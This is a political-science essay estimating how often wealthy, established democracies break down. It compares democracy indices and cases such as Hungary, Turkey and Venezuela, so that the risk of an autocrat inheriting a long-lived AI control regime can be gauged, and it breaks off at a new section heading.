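# How Often Wealthy, Established Democracies Break Down, and What Risk AI Control Regimes Should Assume

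## The question and the terms it needs

An AI control regime is a lasting institution with power to license, monitor, halt or seize advanced AI systems or the computing resources they need. Suppose a rich democracy founds one now and intends it to last 30 or 50 years. In the United States, 50 years is about twelve presidential terms. The founders cannot know who will win the later elections, or whether a sitting president could still lose one. They have to assume some chance that a government no longer bound by democratic checks will one day run the institution.

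That chance, the inheritance risk, is more exactly the probability that a government no longer restrained by democratic checks will hold the regime's powers at some time in the regime's life. This includes temporary control. An autocrat who takes over the regime in its twentieth year and loses office in its twenty-fifth has held those powers for five years, even if the country later recovers. In that time, the autocrat could use the power to shut down dangerous AI systems against the systems an opposition party relies on. A monitoring network that took years to build is also hard to dismantle once a ruler has found other uses for it.

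Founders who underestimate the risk of democratic breakdown may build a ready-made tool for a future autocrat, while overestimating it may lead them to put so many limits on the institution that it cannot do its job.

No AI control regime has existed long enough to show how often such regimes fail. But there is a long record of democracies that fell or survived, which political scientists have studied for decades. The most relevant cases are wealthy, established democracies. A workable definition is a country with income per head above about $20,000 in 2011 prices and at least 40 unbroken years of democracy. Britain and Sweden easily meet both criteria. Poland is rich enough, but its democracy dates only from around 1989, so it is too young to qualify.

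### Kinds of regime, and ways of losing a democracy

Much of the vocabulary comes from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg that scores countries from expert surveys. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) sorts countries into four types. An electoral democracy has free, fair and recurring multiparty elections and the freedoms these need, such as free speech and the right to form parties. A liberal democracy also has civil liberties, the rule of law and effective checks on the executive. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that are not free or fair enough to count as democratic; according to Our World in Data, its citizens lack some of the freedoms that would make the vote meaningful. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for the executive. At the end of 2025 the world had 31 liberal democracies,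 56 electoral democracies, 57 electoral autocracies and 35 closed autocracies.

Democratic breakdown is a country's fall from democracy to autocracy, by coup or by an elected government's own acts. In this scheme it means crossing the line between electoral democracy and electoral autocracy (where to put that line on an index is disputed). Both kinds of regime hold elections, so people living through a breakdown may not agree that one has happened. Turkey is an example. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan answered a failed coup in July 2016 with a sweeping crackdown on the opposition, universities and the press, and within two years had turned a largely ceremonial presidency into a powerful one. Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, place the end of Turkish electoral democracy sometime between 2016 and 2018, and concede that the date depends on whom one asks.

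Backsliding is a wider term that covers any marked loss of democratic quality, whether or not it ends in breakdown. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016), the usual reference, defines it as the "state-led debilitation or elimination of the political institutions sustaining an existing democracy". Poland backslid from 2015 under the Law and Justice party. The party lost power after the 2023 election, and a coalition under Donald Tusk began trying to undo its changes. Nord and colleagues class Poland among the countries that turned around before breaking down. However, its score in 2025 was still below that of 2015, and some of the previous government's changes have proved hard to reverse.

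Breakdowns also differ in who causes them. In *The hunt for stable democracy*, Svolik (2014) describes a coup as the removal of a democratically elected government by the armed or security forces. Chile's military did this to Salvador Allende in 1973. In an incumbent takeover, elected leaders end the democracy, most often by abolishing or manipulating elections. This may look little like a seizure of power, as in El Salvador under President Nayib Bukele. His party controlled Congress, which replaced judges on the Supreme Court. He won a second term in 2024 although the constitution barred immediate re-election, and in 2025 Congress abolished presidential term limits. Nord and colleagues now list the country as an electoral autocracy.

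Some breakdowns are hard to classify. In Panama in 1951, the president dissolved parliament, set aside the constitution and suspended the supreme court's justices, which provoked a military coup against him. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, attributed the breakdown to the president because he classified cases by the first move from democracy to non-democracy in a given year, but another researcher could reasonably have counted it as a coup.

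Svolik counted 90 breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Of these, 55 were military coups, 27 were takeovers by elected leaders, six happened during civil wars, and two happened in popular uprisings. The mix has since shifted, and according to Brownlee and Miao, most of the recent breakdowns began with elected chief executives.

The distinction matters in practice for an AI control regime. A coup usually happens on a particular date, and officials could in principle refuse to serve the junta from then on. In a takeover, officials keep taking orders through the same chain of command from the same president, who won office lawfully, and there may never be a point at which refusing seems the obvious thing to do. The control regime keeps working under that president, with its staff, legal authority and technical systems intact.

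### Base rates, comparison groups and annual risk

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined group of comparable cases, called the comparison group. For democracies, the natural unit is the country-year, which is one country observed for one year. In an invented example, fifty rich democracies observed for twenty years make up about 1,000 country-years (slightly fewer if any break down, since those leave the count). If two of the democracies break down in that time, the base rate is about 2 in 1,000, or 0.2 percent a year.

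If we add another 1,000 country-years from poor, young democracies and suppose that 28 breakdowns occurred among them, the pooled rate is 30 in 2,000, or 1.5 percent a year, which is seven and a half times the original rate. Both rates are correct for their own groups, so anyone who wants a figure for Sweden has to decide which group Sweden resembles.

A narrow group gives a better match but contains few failures, so the estimate is uncertain. One more breakdown among the fifty rich democracies would raise their rate from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. Even a record with no failures would not prove that the risk is zero. If the true risk were 0.3 percent a year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 country-years. This calculation also overstates how much the data show, because it treats each country-year as independent, while real failures come in clusters.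 Brownlee and Miao note that nearly two-thirds of the world's democracies fell to dictators and occupying armies in the 1920s and 1930s. We may learn little about the next such period from a record that contains none.

The real datasets are larger than the invented one, though less so than one might hope. Brownlee and Miao used 5,563 country-years from 1920 to 2019, divided into 235 unbroken spells of democracy. Only part of this data comes from countries that were both rich and long democratic.

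Annual risk, which statisticians call the hazard, is the chance that a democracy still standing breaks down within the year. A base rate is an average over a whole group, but an annual risk can describe one country at one time and can change as the country grows richer or older. Svolik estimates that the annual risk is about 1 in 33 for a new democracy and about 1 in 200 once it has survived for roughly two decades. Small annual risks accumulate, so even 1 in 200 is not negligible for an institution meant to last 50 years.

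Breakdown is the closest event to the inheritance risk that researchers have counted, but the two are not the same. A president might free himself from the legislature and the courts while still facing elections he could lose. That would not be a breakdown by the definition above. But until voters removed him, a control regime that answered to him would have lost much of the supervision its founders expected.

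### Why the answer is in dispute

Historically, wealthy democracies have almost never broken down. Brownlee and Miao estimate that an average electoral democracy of the early twenty-first century has a little better than a one-in-three chance of lasting twenty years if its income per head is $1,000, and a 97 percent chance if it is $20,000. They treat Turkey as an outlier and expect electoral democracy in wealthy states to survive. Treisman (2023), in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?*, used a different statistical method and similarly found that the odds of breakdown are "extremely low" for a country with the income and political history of the United States.

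Recent scores, however, show decline. Nord and colleagues count 31 liberal democracies in 2025, down from a peak of 45 in 2009. Their new list of declining countries includes Italy and the United Kingdom, and the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years, though it remains an electoral democracy. *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026) argues that older, more historical theories of democratic stability would have pointed to the risk of backsliding in the West, particularly in the United States. If so, the clean record may be partly due to conditions that happened to hold while researchers were collecting it.

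Part of the disagreement arises because the reassuring estimates are about breakdown, while the alarming scores are mostly about democratic quality. In a 2023 talk, Treisman put the odds of an American breakdown very low but thought an erosion of democratic quality quite plausible, according to the summary in *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, from Stanford's Europe Center.

Published counts conflict on how often backsliding leads to breakdown. Brownlee and Miao looked for countries whose score on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by at least 0.1 between 2000 and 2019. They found 30, of which 22 did not break down, and they conclude that backsliding is generally a "nonfatal ailment". Yet they also cite work by Vanessa Boese and colleagues, covering the period since 1900, in which more than two-thirds of the democracies that backslid eventually broke down.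 Timing may explain some of the gap, because a count that stops in 2019 records a country halfway through a slow decline as a survivor. Brownlee and Miao's count also mixes rich countries with poor ones, so it cannot settle how often backsliding leads to breakdown in a country like the United States.

A second difficulty is deciding how much a democracy's age should lower its estimated risk. *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), the research article behind Svolik's figures, found that new democracies become safer from coups as they survive, but found no similar effect for takeovers by incumbents. If that holds for rich countries too, a long democratic history protects them mainly against the kind of breakdown that has become rarer. They may still be in little danger, because wealth may protect them from takeovers even if age does not. Treisman also argues that takeovers now outnumber coups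 because coups have become much less common, and that the rate of takeovers is not unusual by historical standards.

The newest evidence can't settle the matter yet either. In *Trump’s Push for Executive Aggrandizement Puts Democratic Resilience to the Test*, Treisman told Gultasli that "we have to reserve judgment" on whether the United States is going through a challenge that its democratic forces will defeat or a gradual, long-term erosion. Anyone designing a control regime now has to choose a risk estimate before the answer is known.

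Estimating the risk starts with defining breakdown and choosing an index to measure it. The next step is to count the rich, old democracies that have failed. Income, age and political history then give an annual risk for a particular country, which has to be tested against what is known about erosion by elected leaders. Current declines in the United States, Europe and other rich democracies may be a reason to raise that figure. The last step is to project the annual risk over decades and choose the inheritance risk that an AI control regime should assume.

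## Choosing a definition of breakdown and an index to measure it

Forecasting democratic breakdown requires a line between democracy and autocracy, and a yearly judgment of which side each country is on. Four projects have made these judgments for enough countries to support a base rate: V-Dem, Polity, Freedom House and the Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy. They agree on clear cases such as Sweden and North Korea but disagree mostly about countries near the line, and a forecaster's breakdown count depends on how those countries are classified.

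### The four indices

| Index | What it scores | Who scores it | Period | Where democracy begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | Political competition and constraints on the executive, on a scale from −10 to +10 | Researchers at the Center for Systemic Peace in Virginia | 1800 to 2018 | A score of 6 |
| Freedom House | Political rights and civil liberties, each from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free) | Expert analysts, who meet to agree on scores | 1972 onward | The status "free" |
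| Lexical Index | Which electoral conditions a country meets, arranged as a ladder | Svend-Erik Skaaning of Aarhus University and colleagues | 1789 onward | Competitive elections in which virtually all adults may vote |
| V-Dem | Several hundred features of the political system, combined into indices from 0 to 1 | More than 4,200 country experts | 1789 to 2025 | An Electoral Democracy Index above 0.5, plus minimum ratings for the elections themselves |

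The indices score countries similarly. Treisman found that, across country-years, Polity correlates at 0.89 with Freedom House's political rights rating, at 0.86 with V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index and at 0.75 with the Lexical Index. But their cutoffs for democracy differ considerably. In the latest data he had, from 2018 to 2020, 66 percent of the world's countries were democracies by the Lexical Index, 61 percent by Polity, 52 percent by V-Dem and 42 percent by Freedom House.

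Unlike the other indices, Freedom House is not designed to measure democracy itself, though researchers use its "free" label that way. Treisman classes "partly free" countries as non-democracies because two-thirds of partly free country-years are also non-democracies under Polity. The other third are democracies under Polity, so a fall from free to partly free can be much milder than a breakdown.

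The choice of index also changes which cause of breakdown appears most common. In Treisman's classification of past cases, coups caused 51 percent of breakdowns under the Lexical Index, 44 percent under Polity and 23 percent under Freedom House. Elected incumbents caused 39, 49 and 76 percent, respectively. Part of the gap arises because Freedom House's ratings miss every coup before 1972. It probably also reflects Freedom House's milder threshold, which an elected government can cross without abolishing anything.

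### How V-Dem turns ratings into a score

Much of the recent evidence of decline comes from V-Dem's experts. *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, by Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, describes a rating procedure that starts with narrow questions. Hardly any of the experts rate "democracy" as a whole. A specialist in German elections, for example, might rate how much violence accompanied a particular election, choosing from a short list of options with written definitions. According to V-Dem, five or more experts typically rate each indicator independently.

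Experts interpret the rating scale differently. One may give an election 3 out of 4 for fairness, while a stricter colleague gives 2 for the same conduct. Little and Meng found in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* that ratings of the same item usually differ by 20 to 25 percent of the scale, which is nearly a full point. V-Dem's statistical model estimates how strict each expert is and corrects for it. It also gives less weight to experts whose ratings move in the opposite direction from their colleagues'. The model produces a range of plausible values for the indicator, which is generally wider where the experts disagreed more.

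Another statistical step combines these indicators into three scores between 0 and 1, for freedom of association, freedom of expression and clean elections. Each score uses six to nine indicators, and those that tend to move with the others get more weight. Two more scores are based on observable facts, namely the share of citizens with the right to vote and whether the country's top officials hold office through elections.

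The Electoral Democracy Index combines these five scores in two ways and averages the results. The first is their product. The second is a weighted average in which suffrage and elected officials count for one-eighth each and the other three for a quarter each. Because of the multiplication, one very bad score pulls down the whole index, so a free press cannot fully make up for rigged elections.

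A hypothetical country scores 1 for suffrage and for elected officials and 0.8 for everything else. The product is 0.51 and the weighted average 0.85, so the index is 0.68. If the government takes over the main broadcasters and freedom of expression drops to 0.5, the index falls to 0.55. If the next election then lowers the score for clean elections to 0.6, the index falls to 0.48.

V-Dem carries the uncertainty through every step, so the final index also has a range. In the data that Nord and colleagues used, Sweden scored 0.89 for 2025, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the model is right, there is roughly a two-thirds chance that the true value is between about 0.85 and 0.93. V-Dem publishes ranges of this width, called 68 percent credibility intervals, along with its best estimates. Many political scientists would ask for a 95 percent interval, which is roughly twice as wide, before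 calling a change significant.

Two features of the V-Dem data can mislead a forecaster who looks only at the latest year. Experts update the election indicators only in election years, so if a government interferes with how elections are run the year after a vote, much of the effect will not appear until the next election. V-Dem also recalculates the whole dataset every year, as more experts join and the data improve. A country's score for 2018 can therefore change in 2026, and so can the year it crossed a threshold.

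### From a score to a regime type

The four regime types come from the Regimes of the World scheme, which Anna Lührmann and colleagues published in 2018. An electoral democracy must score above 0.5 on the Electoral Democracy Index, and experts must rate it above 2 on scales from 0 to 4 for both free and fair elections and multiparty competition. A liberal democracy must also score above 0.8 on V-Dem's liberal component, which measures individual liberties and checks on the executive, and above 3 out of 4 for both access to justice and transparent, predictable laws. A country that fails the electoral conditions is either an electoral or a closed autocracy.

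In the invented example, the country still counted as a democracy after the attack on the broadcasters, with a score of 0.55. After the bad election it fell to 0.48, which made it an autocracy, but most of the damage came before it crossed the threshold. Given the uncertainty in the scores, it would also be hard to say with confidence that the country had crossed it.

Nord and colleagues deal with this by marking "grey zone" countries, whose uncertainty range overlaps the line between democracy and autocracy. In 2025 there were 13 on the democratic side and eight on the autocratic side. Their best estimate is therefore 87 democracies, but the number could be as low as 74 or as high as 95. They class Mexico, a grey zone country, as an electoral autocracy but allow that it may still be a democracy.

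Nord and colleagues identify decline episodes separately, regardless of whether a country crosses the regime line. They look for a run of years in which the Electoral Democracy Index falls, starting with a drop of more than 0.01 in a year. If the drops add up to more than 0.1 within several years, they count an episode and date its start to the first drop. They treat anything smaller as fluctuation that could come from measurement error.

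The two tests can produce different results. A country that falls from 0.90 to 0.78 has had a decline episode but is still comfortably democratic, while a fall from 0.52 to 0.49 counts as a breakdown but not as a decline episode. Back-dating also makes recent counts provisional. The number of countries in decline in 2021 rose as later data came in, and Nord and colleagues warn that the count for 2025 may also rise.

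### Hungary in 2018 and 2019

The choice of definition and index matters most for Hungary, where it determines whether democracy counts as having broken down by 2018. Hungary has belonged to the European Union since 2004, and by 2018 its income per head was above $20,000 in 2011 prices, but Viktor Orbán's government had been weakening the checks on its own power since 2010.

Hungary clearly had not broken down by Polity's measure, which gave it the maximum score of 10 in 2018, the same as Sweden. It had not broken down under the Lexical Index either, since that index requires only competitive elections with universal suffrage. Opposition parties ran in the 2018 parliamentary election, and in October 2019 their joint candidate won the Budapest mayoralty from an incumbent backed by the governing party.

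Freedom House, however, lowered Hungary from free to partly free in its review of 2018. V-Dem's report on 2019 moved it from electoral democracy to electoral autocracy, and later versions of the dataset put the change in 2018. Hungary was still an electoral autocracy at the end of 2025, when Nord and colleagues no longer placed it in the grey zone.

So two of the four indices record a breakdown, if losing "free" status counts as one, and two do not. Researchers disagree much less about the facts than about how unfair elections can become before a country stops being a democracy. Little and Meng, who doubt that the world as a whole is becoming less democratic, accept that Hungary has backslid. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, another sceptical article, lists Hungary among the countries that backslid and reserves the word "collapse" for Thailand and Venezuela.

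V-Dem's line is also fairly strict. Treisman cites work by Baltz and colleagues, who compared nine yes-or-no measures of democracy and found that their dividing lines all correspond to about 0.40 on V-Dem's index. A country at 0.45 is therefore an autocracy in V-Dem's Regimes of the World scheme but a democracy by the field's usual standard. A government that tilts elections without stealing them can stay between the two lines for years.

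Failures among rich democracies are so few that a single country can noticeably change the base rate. Hungary's democracy dated only from 1990, so Hungary falls outside the narrower group of wealthy established democracies under every index. But if an analyst relaxes the age requirement to get more data, the base rate will depend partly on whether Hungary is included.

### Whether the experts have become gloomier

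All of this assumes that experts apply the same standard from one year to the next. V-Dem's model can correct for an expert who is always harsh, but it probably cannot correct for every expert on a country growing harsher at the same time, as Knutsen and colleagues acknowledge.

Little and Meng suspect that something like this has happened. They argue that the measured change in democracy equals the real change plus any change in the experts' shared bias. Press coverage of backsliding has grown greatly since the early 2000s. Experts who read more about abuses may give lower ratings even if governments behave no worse, and those who volunteer to rate countries may be those who were already most worried.

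They tested the idea by collecting indicators that need little judgment, chiefly whether incumbent parties lose elections, for as many countries as possible from 1980 to about 2020. The rate at which incumbent parties lose rose until about 2000 and has shown no clear trend since. Rulers who ban opponents, control the media or put loyalists in charge of elections usually do so to stay in office, so incumbents should be losing less often if these tactics were spreading successfully. Winners' vote shares in presidential elections and seat shares in legislatures have, if anything, shrunk.

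Most of the other indicators were also reassuring. Between 2000 and 2018, 234 leaders reached the end of a term and could not legally run again. Sixty seriously tried to stay on, and 34 succeeded. There was no clear trend over time, and none of the attempts came from a full democracy. More journalists were in jail, but fewer were murdered. Little and Meng averaged twelve of their indicators into an "objective index", which was close to its all-time high in 2020, while the expert-based indices had slipped.

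In a supportive comment, *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, Treisman (2024) suggested that observers might overestimate the danger because people judge vivid events to be likely, mistake common warning signs for rare disasters, and pay more attention to bad news than to good. He offered these as hypotheses and gave no evidence that they affect V-Dem's experts.

Knutsen and colleagues replied with several tests. They argued that if experts had become gloomier in general, scores should have fallen nearly everywhere. But between 2012 and 2022, only 32 countries fell significantly on the Electoral Democracy Index, while 11 rose and more than 100 did not change significantly. In the countries that declined, ratings fell unevenly, most often for censorship and the repression of civil society and least often for matters such as vote buying. V-Dem also lets experts revise their old ratings,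 so experts whose standards had hardened might be expected to mark down earlier years. Yet fewer than 1.4 percent of experts changed any old rating in 2019 or later, and their revisions were not consistently more pessimistic.

They criticized the objective index even more strongly. Because it includes constitutional term limits, China had a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Turkey's highest score came in 1980, the year of a military coup. Data are missing more often for countries that are becoming less democratic on V-Dem's measure, which biases the world average upward.

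*Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, Freedom House's reply, argues that Freedom House found decline where Little and Meng did not, because its analysts look at civil liberties as well as electoral competition.

The examples of China and Turkey weaken the case for the combined index, but Little and Meng had already warned against using it to score individual countries. Their finding that rulers have not become harder to vote out across the world as a whole still holds. It is weaker evidence about the fairness of elections, because incumbents might have become less popular while running less fair elections, and the two changes could cancel out. Little and Meng mention this possibility but know of no evidence for it.

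V-Dem's tests make it unlikely that its experts have become more pessimistic about countries worldwide. They are less convincing against a bias that mainly affects countries in the news, since that would also produce large declines in a few places and none elsewhere. The revision test is also weaker than it looks, because revisions take effort, and an expert who grows stricter without revising their old scores would create the false decline that Little and Meng describe.

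For a forecast about rich democracies, though, the world average is not the main concern. Little and Meng, both sceptics, note in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that everyone in the debate agrees that backsliding and breakdown are happening in at least some countries. Bias matters most for a country close to the threshold, where a change in the experts' mood that shifts the score by 0.03 could reclassify a democracy as an autocracy. Few enough rich countries are near the threshold that researchers can check each one by looking at what the government did and whether the opposition could still win.

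### The disagreement inside V-Dem

Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators, Michael Coppedge, John Gerring, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Jan Teorell, raise different objections in a commentary published in the 2026 report by Nord and colleagues. All four were among those who replied to Little and Meng. They still stand behind the data, but they question how the report combines the scores, how little attention it gives to uncertainty, and what they call "inflated language". They write that some conclusions about the extent of the global decline are overstated.

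One objection is to weighting countries by population. With weighting, democracy in 2025 was back to its 1978 level, but if every country counts equally, it was back only to its 1995 level. Nord and colleagues defend weighting by arguing that democracy is rule by the people, so it matters how many people enjoy it, and gains in the Seychelles do not make up for losses in India. The four researchers point out that weighting can let a few very large countries drive the whole trend.

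Both methods are legitimate, but they answer different questions. Treisman writes in his comment that population weights describe the average person's experience, while equal weights suit the study of countries. A forecaster estimating how often democracies fail needs equal weights, because India's population of 1.4 billion does not make its history more informative about the risk in Denmark.

The investigators also call the cut-offs between regime types arbitrary. The underlying scores are continuous, so two countries in the same category may differ far more than two on either side of a cut-off. V-Dem's steering committee has endorsed the main indices but not the Regimes of the World categories. The investigators make a similar criticism of the start and end dates of decline episodes, and would rather compare all countries over the same fixed period.

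On that basis, democracy looks much more stable. The average Electoral Democracy Index fell from 0.485 in 2024 to 0.483 in 2025, and 175 of 179 countries showed no statistically significant change on the Liberal Democracy Index. But Nord and colleagues, using the same data, write that democracy faces "existential challenges around the world".

A forecaster can follow the advice on weighting and uncertainty fairly easily. The objection to cut-offs is harder to act on, because breakdown is a yes-or-no event and measuring it requires a cut-off. A forecaster can try more than one and check whether the estimate changes. A flat world average is also weak evidence about any particular country, because a steep fall in one large democracy barely changes the mean across 179 countries.

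### Which definition suits a forecast

The Lexical Index is the best choice if the aim is a definition of breakdown that almost everyone would accept. A country that fails its test no longer has competitive elections, and its data go back to 1789. But it may register a takeover late. Knutsen and colleagues argue that today's successful autocrats avoid blatant, easily documented violations. Such a leader may control the courts and most of the media for years while elections still look competitive. An estimate from this index is therefore best treated as a lower bound on how often democracies break down.

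Polity also has a long record and, unlike the Lexical Index, measures constraints on the executive, which matter a great deal to an AI control regime. But its data end in 2018, and Hungary's perfect score that year suggests that Polity can miss a slow takeover entirely. It is more useful for comparison with older research than for judging current risks.

Freedom House's ratings are current and respond early to the loss of civil liberties. But they begin in 1972, so they leave out the breakdowns of the 1920s and 1930s, and the "partly free" category is too broad to define autocracy.

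There is also a case for defining breakdown as the loss of liberal democracy, which would count a president who escapes the control of the courts and the legislature but could still lose an election. But the threshold for liberal democracy is high. Nord and colleagues class the United Kingdom as an electoral rather than a liberal democracy in 2025, though its government still answers to courts, Parliament and voters. Counting every such case as a breakdown would greatly exaggerate the risk.

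V-Dem's line between electoral democracy and electoral autocracy is the best main definition. It covers more than two centuries up to the present, can detect gradual takeovers by elected leaders, and comes with a published measure of uncertainty. But it depends on expert judgment and on a stricter threshold than most. A sensible forecaster would therefore flag any breakdown still in the grey zone and rerun the count with the Lexical Index. Hungary would count as a breakdown in 2018, with a note that two of the four indices do not count it.

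## Counting the rich, old democracies that have failed

Przeworski and Limongi (1997) produced the best-known count of failed democracies. In *Modernization*, they followed 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990 to learn whether economic development creates democracies or only helps them survive. They found little sign that it creates them, but a strong link between income and survival.

They called a country a democracy if voters chose both the chief executive and the legislature and an opposition had some chance of winning. When they were in doubt about a ruling party that had never lost an election, they called the country a dictatorship. They left out six countries that drew at least half their income from oil. The remaining democracies had 39 breakdowns in 1,611 country-years.

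| Income per head (1985 prices) | Country-years of democracy | Breakdowns | Annual rate | Expected life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 72 | 9 | 12.5% | 8 years |
| $1,001 to $2,000 | 245 | 14 | 5.7% | 18 years |
| $2,001 to $3,000 | 184 | 7 | 3.8% | 26 years |
| $3,001 to $4,000 | 150 | 5 | 3.3% | 30 years |
| $4,001 to $5,000 | 107 | 2 | 1.9% | 54 years |
| $5,001 to $6,000 | 113 | 1 | 0.9% | 113 years |
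| $6,001 to $7,000 | 121 | 1 | 0.8% | 121 years |
| Above $7,000 | 619 | 0 | 0% | No breakdowns |

Expected life is one divided by the annual breakdown rate, so it applies only to a democracy that stays in the same income band. The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, with an income of $6,055 per head in 1975, the year before its military took power. Above that level, 32 democracies accumulated 736 country-years without a breakdown. Incomes shrank in 107 of the country-years above $7,000, but no democracy fell the year after.

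Przeworski and Limongi's $6,055 threshold is in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. US consumer prices roughly doubled between 1985 and 2011 and have roughly tripled since 1985, so the threshold is about $12,700 in 2011 prices and around $18,500 today. The conversion is rough because statisticians also revise the adjustments between countries. The $20,000 line for a wealthy democracy, which is in 2011 prices, is about $9,600 in 1985 prices, or roughly Spain's income per person in 1990.

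Przeworski and Limongi suggest that wealth may protect a democracy by making it less attractive to seize power. In their account, people who seize power gain control of all of a country's income instead of a share, but risk a destructive fight to get it. In a rich country, the extra income is worth less to them, and the economy takes longer to recover from the damage. They present this explanation as plausible but don't claim to have proved it. They did check whether education explained the apparent effect of income, and found that income had the stronger effect.

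However, their classification could miss a democracy that fails gradually. The rules count a party that never loses as a sign of dictatorship. If an elected party slowly tilts the system and then keeps winning, the country may be recorded as a dictatorship all along, and no democracy appears to have failed. Przeworski has since become more cautious about slow decline. According to Heideman's review, *How Democracies End* (2020), he still considers collapse in rich countries very unlikely in his later book *Crises of Democracy*, but sees backsliding as a real possibility.

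### The cases that test the rule

The table below lists the failures that people most often cite against the idea that rich or old democracies are safe. The incomes up to 1976 are Przeworski and Limongi's estimates converted to 2011 prices, and the German figure is little better than a guess.

| Breakdown | Income per head (2011 prices) | Years of democracy | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1933 | About $3,000 | 14 | Chancellor and his party |
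| Greece, 1967 | About $6,600 | Under 20 | Army officers |
| Chile, 1973 | About $8,300 | About 40 | Armed forces |
| Uruguay, 1973 | About $8,400 | 30 to 40 | Elected president, with the army |
| Argentina, 1976 | About $12,700 | 3 | Armed forces |
| Venezuela, 2008 | At most $19,000 | 51 | Elected president |
| Malaysia, 2014 | $22,000 | Disputed | Governing coalition |
| Turkey, 2018 | $19,000 | Under 40 | Elected president |
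| Hungary, 2018 | $26,000 | 28 | Elected government |

Germany, the most commonly cited case, was neither a rich nor an old democracy. In *The Real Lessons of the Interwar Years*, Cornell, Møller and Skaaning (2017) identified 44 periods of democracy between 1918 and 1939, 27 of which ended in breakdown. But among the European countries and former British settler colonies, 12 had at least ten years of democracy before the First World War, including Britain, France, Denmark and the United States, and democracy survived in all of them. Germany, Austria and Italy had developed economies and long constitutional traditions, but became democracies only around the end of the war.

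The interwar survivors are useful evidence because most of them were far poorer than rich democracies are now. Przeworski and Limongi put Britain's income in 1911 at about $3,000 in 1985 prices, half of Argentina's when its democracy later fell. Something other than modern wealth therefore helped these countries through the Depression. It may not have been the age of their democracies, since Cornell and colleagues point out that the old democracies also had more developed economies and stronger civil societies than most of those that fell. The sample is also small, with twelve countries over two decades giving only about 250 country-years.

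Argentina accounts for four of the nine democratic breakdowns after 1950 that Przeworski and Limongi recorded at incomes above $3,000 per person in 1985 prices. The others were in Greece, Chile, Uruguay, Suriname and Fiji. Argentina's democracy was very young each time because the previous breakdown had been so recent. Chile is a better test of whether age protects a democracy. It had returned to democracy in the 1930s and had been democratic for about four decades by 1973, though its income was less than half of the $20,000 line.

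Venezuela comes closer to being both rich and old. The Lexical Index dates its breakdown to 2008, under President Hugo Chávez, after 51 years of democracy. The richest democracy to break down on that index was Turkey in 2018, with an income of about $19,000 per person, so Venezuela's income cannot have been higher. Much of Venezuela's income came from oil, which can make a country look more developed than it is.

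Malaysia is a weaker case than its income suggests. Polity is the only main index that records a breakdown there in 2014. Przeworski and Limongi classed the country as a dictatorship from independence in 1957 until their data ended in 1990. The coalition that supposedly ended Malaysian democracy in 2014 lost the next election, in 2018, and handed over power. Nord and colleagues now class Malaysia as an electoral democracy, but in the grey zone.

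Turkey and Hungary are harder to explain away because their incomes were well above Argentina's 1975 level. But a coup had interrupted Turkish democracy in 1980, and Hungary had been democratic for less than three decades. None of the nine countries clearly had both an income above $20,000 and 40 years of unbroken democracy when its democracy failed.

### The records, and what they leave out

Treisman checked each index and found no democracy that had broken down at an income above about $26,000 or after more than 52 years, leaving aside foreign occupations.

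| Index and line crossed | Richest breakdown | Oldest breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Polity, below 6 | Malaysia 2014, $22,000 | Greece 1915, 52 years |
| Lexical Index, competitive elections lost | Turkey 2018, $19,000 | Venezuela 2008, 51 years |
| V-Dem, electoral democracy lost | Hungary 2018, $26,000 | India 2019, 43 years |
| V-Dem, liberal democracy lost | Poland 2016, $25,000 | Portugal 2020, 44 years |
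| Freedom House, "free" status lost | Hungary 2018, $26,000 | Not counted, as ratings begin in the 1970s |

Greece's 52-year record is the least secure. In 1915 King Constantine I twice forced out the elected prime minister, Eleftherios Venizelos, over whether to enter the First World War. Polity classifies Greece as a democracy for the half-century before that. Cornell and colleagues, who require genuinely competitive elections, count fewer than ten years of Greek democracy before the war. If they are right, the oldest democracy to fail was Venezuela's.

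India's figure has also changed. According to the Indian news site The Wire, V-Dem's 2025 report found that India fell into the autocratic half of the grey zone in 2017 and into clear autocracy in 2019. If we date the failure to 2017, Indian democracy was about 41 years old when it failed.

Researchers usually exclude foreign occupations because they want to know how often democracies fail from within. Germany's invasions in 1940 ended democracy in Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg regardless of what their own politicians did. Counting these cases would break the record for the oldest democracy to fail, since Przeworski and Limongi date Norwegian democracy to 1884, making it 56 years old in 1940.

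France in 1940 is a less clear case. Its democracy dated from 1875 by the same reckoning, and after the military defeat its own parliament voted full powers to Marshal Philippe Pétain. Treisman classifies this as an invasion, which seems fair, because the vote probably would not have happened without the German army. Still, the founders of an AI control regime would have to consider conquest separately, because the usual breakdown rates exclude it.

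Polity also records a French breakdown in 1958, when an army revolt in Algeria brought Charles de Gaulle back to power. The National Assembly voted him into office, voters approved his new constitution in a referendum, and competitive elections followed within months. Treisman excludes the case because it fits none of his categories. It would not have broken either record, since France had restored democracy only after the liberation in 1944.

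The exclusion of the United States matters more. Polity's main dataset ends in 2018, but its researchers later scored the country at 5 for 2020, one point short of a democracy. If that score is right, American democracy broke down after more than two centuries, at an income of about $55,000. Treisman rejects the score as inconsistent with Polity's practice. It implied that Donald Trump faced weaker constraints than Robert Mugabe had in Zimbabwe, and Polity had kept the American score for constraints on the executive at its maximum through the loyalty purges of the McCarthy years.

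His objections are convincing, particularly because Trump lost the 2020 election and left office. But the claim that no rich, old democracy has ever failed depends on accepting them.

### Whether Mauritius breaks the record

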